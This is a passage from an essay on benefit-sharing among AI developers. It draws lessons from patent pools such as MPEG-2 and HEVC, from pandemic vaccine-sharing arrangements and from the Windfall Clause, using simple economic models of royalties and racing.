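Sullivan & Cromwell, the pool's law firm, asked the Justice Department for a business review letter in April 1997. The *Request for Business Review Letter* (1997) lists fees of $4 for a device that encodes or decodes video, $6 for one that does both, and 4 cents for a film on DVD. The $6 fee was 1.5% of the price of a $400 camcorder.

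The department approved the plan in June. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Approves Proposal for Joint Licensing of Patents* (1997), Joel Klein, the acting head of its antitrust division, thought the pool would capture the benefits of joint licensing with little risk to competition. He was relying on five conditions:

- The pool contained only essential patents, meaning those that a company could not avoid infringing if it followed the standard. Essential patents have no substitutes, so the owners could not use the pool to end competition between rival patents.
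- An independent expert settled disputes about which patents were essential. An owner earns more if its unnecessary patents get in, so it is a poor judge of them.
- Every owner remained free to license its patents outside the pool. A manufacturer that disliked the pool's terms could go to the owners directly.
- Any manufacturer could get the licence, on terms as good as any other licensee's. Several owners made video equipment themselves and might otherwise have charged their competitors more.
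- Licensees had to offer their own essential patents to the owners and to one another, but they could charge a reasonable royalty and kept full control of their other inventions. This narrow grantback stopped a company from using the pool while overcharging everyone else for its own patent.

The department took the expert's independence seriously. When Philips, Sony and Pioneer proposed a DVD pool the next year, they planned to hire the expert themselves. Klein (1998), replying to their request for review in *Response to Koninklijke Philips Electronics, N.V.'s, Sony Corporation of Japan's*, called this mechanism flawed but accepted it because the companies had promised that whatever the expert concluded would not affect the expert's pay or chances of future work.

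The MPEG-2 patent owners also kept their business information from one another. Only outside accountants could check a manufacturer's sales, and they could report only the royalties due. Without such limits, competitors could use a pool to learn one another's sales and coordinate prices.

Patent owners still had a small advantage under equal fees. MPEG LA distributed royalties according to the number of patents each owner had contributed, so a manufacturer with three of the 27 got back about 44 cents of every $4 it paid, before expenses. But fees did not become the barrier they had been in radio. The licence limited any increase at its first renewal to 25%, and in 2002 the fee for a device that both encoded and decoded video fell from $6 to $2.50. According to Via LA's *MPEG-2*, the fee has been 35 cents since 2018, and the only patents still in force are in Malaysia.

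The grantback covered future patents, but only those essential to a standard the committee had already finished. The aircraft manufacturers had promised far more. In *Cross-Licensing and Antitrust Law*, a speech given four days after the date of the MPEG-2 request, Klein (1997) said their agreement meant that "any innovation, no matter how revolutionary, would be thrown into the pot". He thought the government was right to accept this in wartime, when it needed aircraft quickly, but doubted that the same promise would be justified in ordinary circumstances.

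An advance agreement among AI developers would resemble the aircraft promise more than the MPEG-2 grantback. Klein advised companies planning a pool to ask whether members must share only improvements or everything they invent in the field, and whether they may also license their inventions independently. AI developers would need good answers to both questions. Klein also warned that the price of a new invention might be too low if the inventor's competitors set it.

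### Why a pool can lower prices or raise them

Suppose two companies each own a patent that every video player needs. Manufacturers would sell 12 million players if there were no royalties, and a million fewer for every dollar of royalties on each player.

If the owners set their royalties separately, each charges $4. If one charges $4, the other sells licences for 8 − *r* million players at a royalty of *r* dollars, and its income, *r*(8 − *r*) million dollars, is largest when *r* is 4. The total royalty is therefore $8, manufacturers sell 4 million players, and each owner earns $16 million.

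If the owners license their patents together at a total royalty of *R*, their joint income is *R*(12 − *R*), which is largest at $6. Manufacturers then sell 6 million players and pay $2 less in royalties on each, while each owner's income rises to $18 million. The total royalty falls because an owner that raises its own royalty also reduces the other's sales. It ignores that loss when it acts alone, but takes it into account when the two share their income.

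Now suppose a manufacturer needs only one of the two patents. Separate owners would undercut each other until the royalty was close to zero, but a pool could still charge $6. The pool would therefore cost manufacturers almost $6 more per player when the patents are substitutes, even though it saved them $2 per player when the patents were complements.

Summit and VISX, two makers of lasers for eye surgery, ran a patent pool that American regulators placed in the second category. *Antitrust Analysis of Portfolio Cross-Licensing Agreements and Patent Pools*, a chapter of a 2007 report by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, describes the case. The two companies were the only ones with US approval to sell lasers for one kind of vision correction. Each agreed to pay the pool $250 for every operation doctors performed with its machines, and both then charged doctors $250 an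 operation. Either company could stop the pool from licensing anyone else, and the pool licensed no outsiders in six years.

The Federal Trade Commission challenged the pool in 1998. The companies argued that their patents might block each other, but the commission replied that they could have solved this with ordinary cross-licences that did not set prices or keep competitors out. The companies settled and dissolved the pool.

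Many patents are neither pure complements nor pure substitutes, and the economists Lerner and Tirole argue that regulators need to look beyond these extremes. A manufacturer may license two patents when royalties are low because its product works best with both, but it may drop one when royalties are high, so the two patents begin to compete.

Lerner and Tirole's best-known result is that regulators can often avoid this problem, without undermining useful pools, by requiring that owners stay free to license their patents separately. In the example with substitutes, the pool charges $6 and each owner earns $18 million. An owner that also offers its patent separately for $5.90 takes nearly all the customers and earns almost $36 million. The other owner then lowers its own price, and competition returns. If the patents are complements, a manufacturer needs both and would pay $8 for separate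 licences, so it still buys from the pool at $6.

An owner who is free to license separately may choose not to. The 2007 chapter notes that owners can generally refuse a separate licence or set its price, but that the agencies would be concerned if a pool's members coordinated those decisions to hold back a competitor. Brenner (2009), whose abstract appears in *Patent Pool Literature Review*, finds that separate licensing is not an efficient antitrust tool in general. In Brenner's model, it works better when combined with exclusive membership, which keeps useful pools stable and makes harmful ones unstable.

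AI developers' models are largely substitutes, so a contract that made each developer pay the others a fixed fee for every customer would look uncomfortably like the laser pool. Sharing complementary techniques would be closer to the MPEG-2 pool, but the MPEG-2 expert could compare public patents with a published standard. An expert reviewing an AI agreement would have to judge secret techniques without any document that lists what a frontier model needs.

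### HEVC divides the owners

HEVC, a standard completed in 2013, compresses video much more efficiently than MPEG-2. MPEG LA opened a patent pool for it in 2014. Other patent owners launched a rival pool, HEVC Advance, in 2015, and a third group, Velos Media, followed in 2017. Some owners joined none of the three, so a manufacturer that paid all three could still be sued.

The pools' patents were largely complements, since a manufacturer needed the essential patents in all of them. In the video player example, three pools that set their prices separately would charge $3 each, raising the total royalty from $6 to $9 and cutting sales by half, to 3 million players. If two independent owners also charged royalties, each of the five sellers would charge $2, for a total of $10. Together they would earn $20 million, compared with $36 million for a single pool.

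Some large customers responded by creating a substitute. In 2015 Google, Amazon, Netflix, Microsoft and several other companies formed the Alliance for Open Media to develop AV1, a compression format that anyone could use without paying the members royalties. These companies make most of their money from services, advertising and devices, so cheap compression was worth more to them than licence fees. Their promise not to charge royalties could not bind patent owners outside the alliance, who might still demand payment if AV1 used their inventions.

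AV1 has put pressure on the paid pools. Ritti (2025), in *Combined Access Advance, Via LA codec pools could fend off AV1 threat*, describes it as gaining ground with major streaming platforms and chipmakers. On 15 December 2025, Access Advance (2025), which runs the HEVC Advance pool, announced that it had bought Via Licensing Alliance's competing programme for HEVC and its successor, VVC. Via had earlier taken over MPEG LA's pools.

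The purchase put two of the main HEVC pools under one company, but ip fray's *Access Advance acquires Via Licensing Alliance's HEVC, VVC patent pools* reports that their licensing would remain separate at first. In the example, combining two of the five sellers would lower the total royalty from $10 to $9.60, but only if they set a single price rather than just sharing an administrator.

The paid pools have kept their customers so far. Access Advance (2026) reported that every licensee in good standing with an option to leave had renewed, and that several lawsuits had ended in licences. This is the company's own account, and a manufacturer may renew because it still needs HEVC, even if it dislikes the terms. Google was among the licensees. Ritti also lists Google and Microsoft among the companies whose technology the purchase brought together, so founders of the free alternative take part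 in the paid system. A large AI developer could similarly join a benefit-sharing agreement while supporting a rival to it.

### Why an owner gains by staying out

Owners would seem to have good reason to join a single pool if it earns more for everyone. Suppose nine companies each own one essential patent for the video player. If they license separately, each charges $1.20 per player, for a total royalty of $10.80. Manufacturers then sell only 1.2 million players, and each owner earns $1.44 million. If all nine join a pool, they charge $6 per player in total and earn $4 million each.

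But if eight owners have already joined, the ninth is one of only two sellers, so it can charge $4 and earn $16 million. The other eight split the pool's $16 million and get $2 million each. The ninth owner benefits because the others have cut their combined royalty from $9.60 to $4, which lets it charge much more.

The temptation grows with the number of owners, because a member's share of the pool shrinks while the last outsider's income stays the same:

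| Number of owners | Each earns if all join | The last owner earns by staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $18 million | $16 million |
| 3 | $12 million | $16 million |
| 4 | $9 million | $16 million |
| 9 | $4 million | $16 million |

The pool's remaining members can make the same calculation. If a second owner leaves the pool of eight, that owner's income rises from $2 million to $9 million. The seven that stay get about $1.3 million each, less than they would earn if nobody had formed a pool. An agreement that binds only if every owner signs would remove the reward for holding out, but it would let any owner block the pool.

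An owner can also profit by joining late. The 2007 chapter describes sellers that delay negotiations to be the last to agree. By then, the manufacturer has bought all the other licences and cannot use them without the final one. If the manufacturer has already built a factory, the last seller can demand even more.

Patent owners that stay out of a video compression pool still face some limits. The MPEG-2 owners had promised the standards body to license their essential patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Such a promise still applies if an owner leaves the pool, though it does not specify a price. The pool's grantback clause also required a company that needed the pool's licence to offer its own essential patents in return. If the company refused a member a fair licence and then sued that member, the member could withdraw its patents from the company's licence.

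Klein concluded that the similar grantback in the DVD pool would ease the holdout problem but not eliminate it. The grantback has no effect on a patent owner that makes no products, because that owner does not need a licence from the pool.

*To join or not to join* (Layne-Farrar and Lerner, 2011) studied pools based on technical standards, where researchers can identify fairly clearly which patents were eligible, and found that companies with both patents and products were more likely to join. Such companies pay royalties as well as collect them, so they benefit when total royalties fall. A company that relies on licence fees has less to gain. Elias Howe was in that position when he held out in the sewing machine industry.

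Mattioli's *Patent Pool Outsiders* reports that most patent pools are incomplete and that patent owners stay out in the hope of higher royalties. Even the MPEG-2 pool, after its well-publicised search, included "most, but not all" of the essential patents, according to its own lawyers.

### How to divide the royalties

Owners may also stay out because they dislike their share. Dividing royalties by the number of patents, as the MPEG-2 owners did, is simple and avoids arguments about what each invention is worth. But suppose one of the nine patents covers the central idea of the standard and the other eight cover details that engineers could replace in the next version. Equal division gives each owner $4 million. The owner of the central patent could reasonably expect more by bargaining alone, while the other eight owners would be happy to stay.

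Counting patents also rewards companies for collecting them. If each of the eight other owners obtained a second essential patent, the central patent's share would fall from a ninth to a seventeenth, or from $4 million to about $2.1 million, even though the invention would be just as valuable.

Layne-Farrar and Lerner found that, among companies that joined a pool, those whose contributions had similar value appeared more likely to accept dividing royalties by patent count. In one DVD pool, Philips, Sony and Pioneer negotiated their shares without regard to the number of patents, while in the other, six companies led by Toshiba counted patents and adjusted for their age. Negotiation can keep an owner of especially valuable patents in the pool, but the other members have to agree on how much its contribution is worth and accept smaller shares.

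AI developers would find this harder than patent owners do, because they would be dividing the value of systems that nobody had built yet.

### Which AI developers would stay out?

An AI developer usually cannot block others the way a patent owner can, because rivals do not need its permission to build their own models. It gains by staying out of a benefit-sharing agreement when the members give something up.

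Suppose four equally matched developers compete for a prize worth 100 units, so each expects 25. If three of them agree to share any winnings but change nothing else, the fourth still expects 25. But suppose the agreement also leads the three to slow down and take more care, as intended, and each becomes half as likely to win as the outsider. The outsider then has a 40% chance of winning and expects 40 units, while each member expects 20. The more an agreement slows its members down, the more a company can gain by staying out, although the outsider would also suffer if its own haste caused a disaster.

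The AI developer likely to lead would object to equal shares, as the company with the central patent would. The developer might also prefer to delay an agreement until its next model showed how far ahead it was, because it would then have a stronger bargaining position.

A well-funded latecomer has a different reason to wait, because it can let others negotiate the agreement, learn from what they publish and join once it knows whether it is likely to win. Members could discourage this by giving early signatories better terms. Access Advance does this with manufacturers, and planned to raise its HEVC rates by 25% for those that signed after 31 December 2025. It then postponed the increase and extended the deadline to 30 June (Access Advance, 2026). Each extension gives late signers more reason to expect another, so AI developers would need a deadline they were willing to enforce.

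A foreign developer might want to join but need its government's permission to share technology. It might also doubt that a court in the leader's country would make the leader pay. Government pressure brought reluctant American aircraft manufacturers into their pool, but a government has much less power over companies abroad. If the foreign developer stayed out, the members would still have a reason to race it.

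An open-weight developer may have the least to gain. It already gives its models away, and an agreement to keep shared research within the group would prevent it from publishing models that used that research. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, would have both this reason to stay out and the one that applies to foreign developers.

An open-weight developer outside the agreement could limit the members' combined power, just as AV1 limits what the HEVC pools can charge. Customers could switch to its free model if it was good enough. But it would also make it harder for the members to slow down, because anyone could use its published models to continue the race without having promised anything.

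## Pandemic vaccines: promises made before and during the emergency

Vaccine manufacturers have promised a share of vaccines they have not yet made, for a pandemic that has not yet begun, whereas the owners of video patents bargained over a finished standard. Health officials also asked companies to share during the COVID-19 emergency in 2020. Comparing the two efforts helps test whether companies are more willing to make such promises before the valuable product exists.

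### Virus samples in exchange for future vaccine

Influenza vaccine manufacturers get samples of new strains from a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). Poorer countries supplied many of these samples but struggled to buy the vaccines made from them. In the mid-2000s, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu in protest. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, richer countries bought more vaccine and got it earlier, while WHO distributed 78 million donated doses.

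In 2011 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which requires manufacturers that receive virus samples from WHO's laboratory network to sign a contract. Under WHO's model contract, makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six options. These include donating 10% of their pandemic vaccine, reserving 10% for WHO at affordable prices, licensing their technology to manufacturers in developing countries, and making similar promises for antiviral drugs. The vaccine percentages are negotiable between 5% and 20%.

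*Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, 2026) explains that a company that has promised WHO 10% of its doses must hand over 10 of every 100 as it makes them, so WHO does not have to wait until richer customers have theirs.

Most of the first nine vaccine makers to sign promised to donate about 8% of their output and reserve about 2% for WHO to buy cheaply. On those terms, a company that made 500 million doses would donate 40 million, sell 10 million to WHO and sell the other 450 million as it liked. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts about whether WHO has had the bargaining power that the framework's negotiators expected.

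The nine agreed to provide doses, but none promised to share the technology or know-how that would help new competitors. The contracts therefore share benefits with the public but leave the balance of power among manufacturers largely unchanged.

The contracts also took a long time to negotiate. Two years after the framework's adoption, Intellectual Property Watch's *World Health Assembly pandemic flu framework clears committee* (2013) named only one vaccine maker that had signed, GlaxoSmithKline. In 2022, 44% of the 32 eligible vaccine and antiviral makers had signed, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023).

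By July 2026, WHO had 17 contracts with vaccine makers. Rawlings and colleagues, who work at WHO, estimate that the signatories will produce 87% of future pandemic vaccines and have promised WHO about 11% of the world total. In the best case, that would be 940 million doses in the first year. The 2023 report put the promised share at about 10% and the volume at more than 420 million doses, so most of the increase in doses comes from a higher estimate of world production. At two doses per person, 940 million doses would vaccinate about 6% of the world's population.

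A company's obligation begins when it makes vaccine for an influenza pandemic. WHO sets the timetable after consulting the company and an advisory group. Disputes that the two sides cannot settle must go to binding arbitration. The model contract sets no penalty for failing to deliver, and it leaves liability, termination and governing law for each company to negotiate.

Nobody knows how well these terms would work, because WHO has never called on the contracts. They cover only influenza, so they did not apply to COVID-19. Companies have still had to make annual payments, which WHO spends on preparing countries for a pandemic. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts the total collected at $350 million.

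A manufacturer can also avoid signing by getting samples directly from a country, or by designing a vaccine from a virus's published genetic sequence without a physical sample. WHO tracks sample shipments through a public online system, but it has no comparable control over a company that downloads a sequence.

### What vaccine developers would not share during COVID-19

In May 2020 WHO and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool and invited companies and researchers to share patents, data and know-how for vaccines, treatments and tests. Public research bodies supplied most of what the pool received. Spain's national research council licensed an antibody test in 2021, and the US National Institutes of Health licensed 11 technologies in 2022, including a stabilised form of the virus's spike protein. Medigen, a Taiwanese company, offered a vaccine in August 2023, after the emergency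 had ended.

Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna and AstraZeneca contributed nothing to the pool. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the idea "nonsense" and "dangerous" before the pool opened. Drug companies argued that patents had paid for the research that made a fast response possible. Medicines Law & Policy's *Sharing know-how/trade secrets during a pandemic* (2023) explains that companies share only as far as they can while still making enough profit to keep attracting investors.

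The pool also offered the developers little in return. They already had large orders from governments, and they could choose their own manufacturing partners. AstraZeneca, for example, licensed the Serum Institute of India to produce its vaccine. A private licence let AstraZeneca choose the recipient and set the terms, whereas through a pool its methods might have reached companies that would later compete with it.

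To make a vaccine, manufacturers needed know-how as well as permission to use the patents. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach other manufacturers how to make its vaccine. When WHO set up a centre in South Africa to spread mRNA vaccine production to poorer countries, scientists there had to work out a process without Moderna's help. A promise by AI developers not to sue one another would have the same weakness, because it would not require them to share know-how.

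### Licences for COVID-19 pills

Some companies did agree to share during the emergency. The Medicines Patent Pool, which the health agency Unitaid set up in 2010, obtains licences from drug companies and passes them on to manufacturers of cheap generic drugs. In October 2021 Merck licensed its COVID-19 pill, molnupiravir, to the pool for 105 countries. In November Pfizer licensed its pill, Paxlovid, for 95 countries with about 53% of the world's population. Both companies waived royalties while WHO classed COVID-19 as an international emergency.

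The licences left out rich countries and many middle-income ones. Neither allowed generic manufacturers to supply Brazil or China, and Pfizer's also excluded Argentina, Malaysia and Thailand. Chinese manufacturers could make the pills for export but not sell them at home under the licence.

This pattern predates COVID-19. *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2020) reports that the pool's negotiations often leave out upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil and China because drug companies regard them as large commercial markets. Pfizer's licence for its pill likewise covered mainly countries where the company expected to earn little, so it could license the pill and still refuse to share its vaccine technology. A pill is also much easier to copy than a vaccine once a manufacturer has permission.

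An AI developer could make a similar offer by licensing its winning model cheaply for use in poorer countries. People there would benefit, but the developer would keep its most profitable customers, and its rivals would be no closer to catching up.

### How much the Medicines Patent Pool increased supply

Galasso and Schankerman measured the pool's effect on drugs for HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. They followed 173 products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018 and recorded whether any generic manufacturer had a licence for each product in each country, including licences granted outside the pool. Like Lampe and Moser, they compared changes inside the pool with changes outside it.

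Joining made it more than five times as likely that at least one generic manufacturer had a licence. Galasso and Schankerman (2022) later repeated the analysis with 216 products and 177 countries, and found that joining raised the probability of a licence by 66 percentage points and added an average of 4.6 licensing deals.

The pool might have chosen drugs that generic manufacturers were about to license anyway. The researchers tested this on 83 products that the pool had wanted in 2010. The pool opened negotiations for all of them but obtained only 38.5%. The increase was still 60 percentage points when the researchers compared the products the pool obtained with those it failed to obtain.

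The effect on supply was much smaller. In the countries with sales data, joining the pool made a licence more than seven times as likely but raised the probability that a generic manufacturer launched the drug by only 40%. The main reason is that the pool licenses many countries as a bundle. A manufacturer that wants to sell in five countries may have to take a licence for a hundred, and the other 95 licences add no supply. The original companies also became less active in a country after their drug joined the pool.

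These figures may understate the benefit, because the sales data covered only 32 countries, most of them middle-income, and generic manufacturers take time to launch a drug. The quantity sold did rise, and prices fell. The estimated value to patients and companies was at least $27 million between 2010 and 2018, while the pool's operating costs from 2010 to 2015 were about $23 million.

The Conversation's *Pharma's expensive gaming of the drug patent system is successfully countered* describes separate research that found no loss of innovation. Companies in the pool could put more resources into new drugs, while outsiders studied new uses for the pooled drugs. Lampe and Moser's New Deal pools had reduced patenting. The results probably differ because members of the New Deal pools shared technology with competitors in their main market, while drug companies shared it where they had little to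 lose.

### Why manufacturers agreed in advance

A manufacturer that signs an influenza contract immediately gets virus samples that help it develop vaccines, whereas contributors to the COVID-19 pool were promised mostly goodwill. An AI agreement would need to offer the front-runner a similar inducement, such as computing power or data that it could not easily get elsewhere.

The promise is also limited, so a manufacturer knows it will keep roughly nine tenths of its output to sell, however severe the pandemic. A share of output also adjusts to events better than a fixed number of doses, because a company owes less if its factory fails and more if it expands. But in Tan's model, a share this small does little to calm a race.

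It also helps that the trigger for vaccine sharing, an influenza pandemic, is a public event that no manufacturer can conceal. AI developers would have to define which capability counts as decisive, and a developer that reached it might keep the model private and deny having done so. An outside evaluator would need access to unreleased models to check.

Vaccine manufacturers also expect to give up less if they make the promise before a pandemic. If the chance of an influenza pandemic in any year is 4%, a manufacturer that promises 10% of its pandemic output gives up an average of 0.4% of that output a year. Once a pandemic has begun, the same promise means giving up the full 10%, 25 times as much. The reduction would be smaller for AI developers that expect a decisive capability soon. If they put the chance at 50% over the life of a contract, promising early would only halve what they expect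 to give up.

However, the influenza contracts and the COVID-19 pool differed in content as well as timing. The contracts secured doses, while the pool was meant for sharing know-how, which influenza manufacturers had also declined to share in advance. Companies were willing to promise doses during COVID-19 when someone would pay for them. WHO's *COVAX Announces new agreement, plans for first deliveries* reports that by January 2021 COVAX, the international scheme for buying and distributing vaccines, had agreements for just over two billion doses. The evidence that companies prefer to share products rather than know-how is therefore stronger than the evidence that they promise more before an emergency.

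The structure of the contracts could also be useful in AI. Each manufacturer signs separately with WHO, so competitors do not have to agree on anything with one another. AI developers would probably face fewer antitrust objections if each made a promise to a public body than if they divided profits among themselves.

### When governments kept the vaccine

Companies had promised COVAX two billion doses, but governments could stop them from delivering. COVAX had counted on the Serum Institute of India as a major supplier, but India banned vaccine exports when infections surged there in 2021, and orders went undelivered for months. Rawlings and colleagues report that after a year of vaccination, only 4% of people in low-income countries had received a full course, while high-income countries had reached 70%.

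COVAX had other problems, including late orders and donated doses that were close to expiring, so the ban does not explain the whole gap. Besides India's ban, Bown (2023) examines concerns about export restrictions in the United States and the European Union, and finds that shortages of vaccine ingredients and equipment created further conflicts between countries.

Governments had behaved similarly in 2009. Australia told its vaccine manufacturer, CSL, to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States. Canada gave its order to a Canadian company because it feared that other countries would block exports. The US government postponed its promised donations until Americans at risk had access to the vaccine.

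The influenza contracts do not solve this problem. They are subject to national export rules, and the early contracts excuse a manufacturer if its government imposes an embargo or seizes the vaccine. A company could therefore deliver nothing without breaking its contract, so arbitration would not help. WHO has asked member states for assurances that they will let manufacturers deliver, but a government under pressure at home could ignore such an assurance.

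Bown proposes a separate agreement under which governments would coordinate subsidies along the vaccine supply chain. More supply would reduce the shortages that tempt governments to ban exports. An agreement between AI developers in different countries would also depend on their governments, which might block the transfer of a powerful model or take control of it. Money would be easier to send abroad than model weights, but a government could block payments too.

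### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members tried to extend the influenza bargain to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. They left the details of sharing virus samples and vaccines to an annex, which they have not yet agreed on. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May* (2026) reports that they still hope to finish by May 2027.

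*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes proposals from the European Union and a group of African countries. Both include a network of laboratories, recognised databases of genetic sequences and binding contracts. They differ over who should hold samples and data, on what conditions users should get them, and when users should begin to owe something in return.

The parties also disagree about how much to settle in advance. One option is to include complete contracts in the annex, and more than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. The alternative is to set minimum requirements and let WHO negotiate with each manufacturer later. Negotiation might bring in more companies, but the influenza contracts show that it can take years and lead to smaller promises.

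The European Union's proposal, published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, sets a target of 20% of a manufacturer's output during a declared pandemic emergency. The South Centre's *SC comments on EU Proposal on PABS of 17 October 2025* (2025) objects that the proposal would not trace the use of genetic sequences or bind companies that receive them from others. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates at the September 2026 talks still had no consensus on which pathogens to cover or how to choose databases.

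Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that countries can get much in return for samples and sequences. A manufacturer can often find the same pathogen elsewhere, and proving that it used a particular sequence may be impractical. Restricting access could also slow research that everyone needs. An agreement among AI developers would have the same problem of proving use if a company owed payment only when it used shared research, because a training method is at least as hard to trace as a genetic sequence.

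Love suggests that governments should enforce sharing when they authorise or buy a product, since a manufacturer cannot sell without their approval or purchases. *Beyond frictionless access* argues instead for standard contracts that companies sign before an emergency, but acknowledges that WHO cannot compel a company that stays out and that national laws or purchasing rules may have to fill the gap. Governments could likewise require AI developers to sign a benefit-sharing agreement before selling services to public agencies, though this would put pressure on a developer only while it needed those customers.

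## Three proposed agreements for AI developers

Under the Windfall Clause, AI developers would promise to share part of their profits if those profits became enormous, much as influenza vaccine manufacturers have promised part of their output to a public body if there is a pandemic. Under a second proposal, developers could hold shares in one another or sell shares to investors around the world. Under a third, they could let rivals use their most advanced models before release.

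### Profits: the Windfall Clause

O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that an AI company sign a contract with a distributor, an organisation that would receive the money and spend it for the common good. The amount owed each year depends on the company's pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the combined output of every country. They offer these rates as an illustration:

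| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share owed of the profit in this band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

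That would be the largest corporate gift in history, but a small part of the prize. In the race model of Bova and colleagues, a pledge of half the prize cut the leader's risk of disaster from 60% to 28%. A pledge of this size would cut it only to 57%. At these rates, a company would have to earn about 32% of gross world product before it owed 40% of its profit.

The clause also bases payments on profit, which a company may earn long after it gains power. With world output above $100 trillion, the 20% rate would not apply until a company earned more than $1 trillion a year. A developer that spent its revenue on computing power could build a decisive lead while reporting little profit. O'Keefe and colleagues consider using market value instead, because executives cannot lower it without angering shareholders. However, a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

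*The Windfall Clause* (2019), an earlier conference paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, gives two reasons to use a clause even though a tax could raise the same money without companies' consent. The clause needs only willing companies rather than a political majority, and it could send money abroad. *The Windfall Clause* also suggests excusing a company whose tax and clause payments together exceed a reasonable limit. Otherwise, a heavy tax on the windfall could leave a signatory owing more than it earned.

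### Would the contract bind?

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the corporation's interests. Delaware courts allow donations that might benefit the company, for example by earning goodwill, as long as the amount is reasonable. Judges have used the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. A company with profits well above 2% of gross world product would owe more than this limit under the clause.

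O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day it is signed. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. If the company discounts future money by 10% a year, those payments are worth about $65 billion in 2019, so the promise has an expected cost of $649 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $447 million that year.

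They compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion, although investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. It would be unfair to call the options excessive in hindsight, because such a gain was very unlikely in 2005.

This argument weakens as the windfall gets closer. If a company had a 10% chance of owing the same payments starting five years after signing, the expected cost would be about $288 billion. Its directors could not defend that as ordinary generosity and would need to show a benefit of similar size, perhaps that the promise made confiscation less likely. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, have more freedom to put a public mission ahead of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that companies would become less willing to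 sign once they had a clear prospect of a windfall.

The contract must also be enforceable. Courts do not usually enforce a promise to make a gift, but the distributor could promise something in return, such as setting up charitable programmes and publicising the company's generosity. American courts also tend to enforce pledges to charity even without a promise in return. In a standard legal example, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two. The university has continued its fundraising campaign in the meantime, so the donor's estate must pay the rest. California and New York require someone to have acted on the promise, but O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up a distributor, or persuading another company to sign, would be enough.

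A company might try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should count the profits of the whole corporate group. The company might also sell its AI to a company that had not signed. But the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller.

### Investors, executives and courts

Investors might prefer developers that had not signed. In the 2060 example, shareholders keep about 90 cents of each dollar of profit, so a signatory would have to sell about 11% more shares than an equally promising rival to raise the same money. The developers most willing to share could fall behind. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this concern and suggest paying the distributor in shares, which would let the company give new investors a stronger claim on the windfall.

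Paying in shares probably would not solve the problem. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling shares, and one that owes shares can buy the same number back for cash, so the cost to investors is much the same. Exempting new shares from the clause would protect new investors, but the company could then keep issuing exempt shares until the original ones were a tiny part of the total. Getting every serious competitor to sign would help more, because investors could not switch to a company that hadn't signed. But a confident front-runner could then block the agreement by refusing to sign.

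The clause could also give executives more power. Suppose a founder owns 2% of the company that earns $5 trillion. Without the clause, the founder's share of the profit is $100 billion. With it, the share falls to $90 billion, but a founder who also chooses the charities directs another $488 billion. For someone with strong political aims, controlling the donated money may be nearly as good as owning it.

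An agreement meant to calm the race could then intensify it. Winning would be more attractive to executives, and losing would be worse, because a rival would control the fund while the loser's own stock market investments earned less.

O'Keefe and colleagues' design reduces this danger by giving the money to a separate distributor. They suggest that the people who run it have legal duties, publish the reasons for their decisions and let outsiders review those decisions. But they also suggest letting companies influence the spending, to make signing more appealing. It would be safer if all signatories named the same recipients in advance, so that the money went to the same places whoever won.

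A donor can give shares to a charity and still control the votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes shares belonging to two charities. A contract that paid in shares would need to specify who votes them.

A company rich enough to owe large sums might ignore a court, or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal costs, and giving the distributor a stake in the company. They also suggest giving the distributor the right to use any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit, but acknowledge that none of this would be enough if the rule of law broke down.

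The company would keep its technology even if it paid in full, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should control that technology. The clause would move some wealth from the winner to the public, but it would not make the signatories more equal in what they could build or give rivals or the public any say in how the winner used its system.

### Ownership: holding shares in a rival

Developers could instead exchange shares before anyone wins. If two developers each owned 20% of the other, and one of them won a prize worth 100 units, the loser would hold shares worth 20 units instead of getting nothing. In Tan's model, with stakes of that size, going first becomes worthwhile at a value of 2.08 instead of 1.25. That helps, but it is far below the 6.25 needed to protect both players.

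A share exchange also gives a front-runner more reason to join than an equal split of the prize does. Suppose the leader is worth $1.5 trillion and the challenger $500 billion. The leader could exchange 10% of its shares for 30% of the challenger's, since each stake is worth $150 billion. These terms already reflect the leader's better prospects. However, market prices cannot reflect an internal model that investors don't know about, so a developer that had secretly pulled ahead would consider its shares too cheap to exchange.

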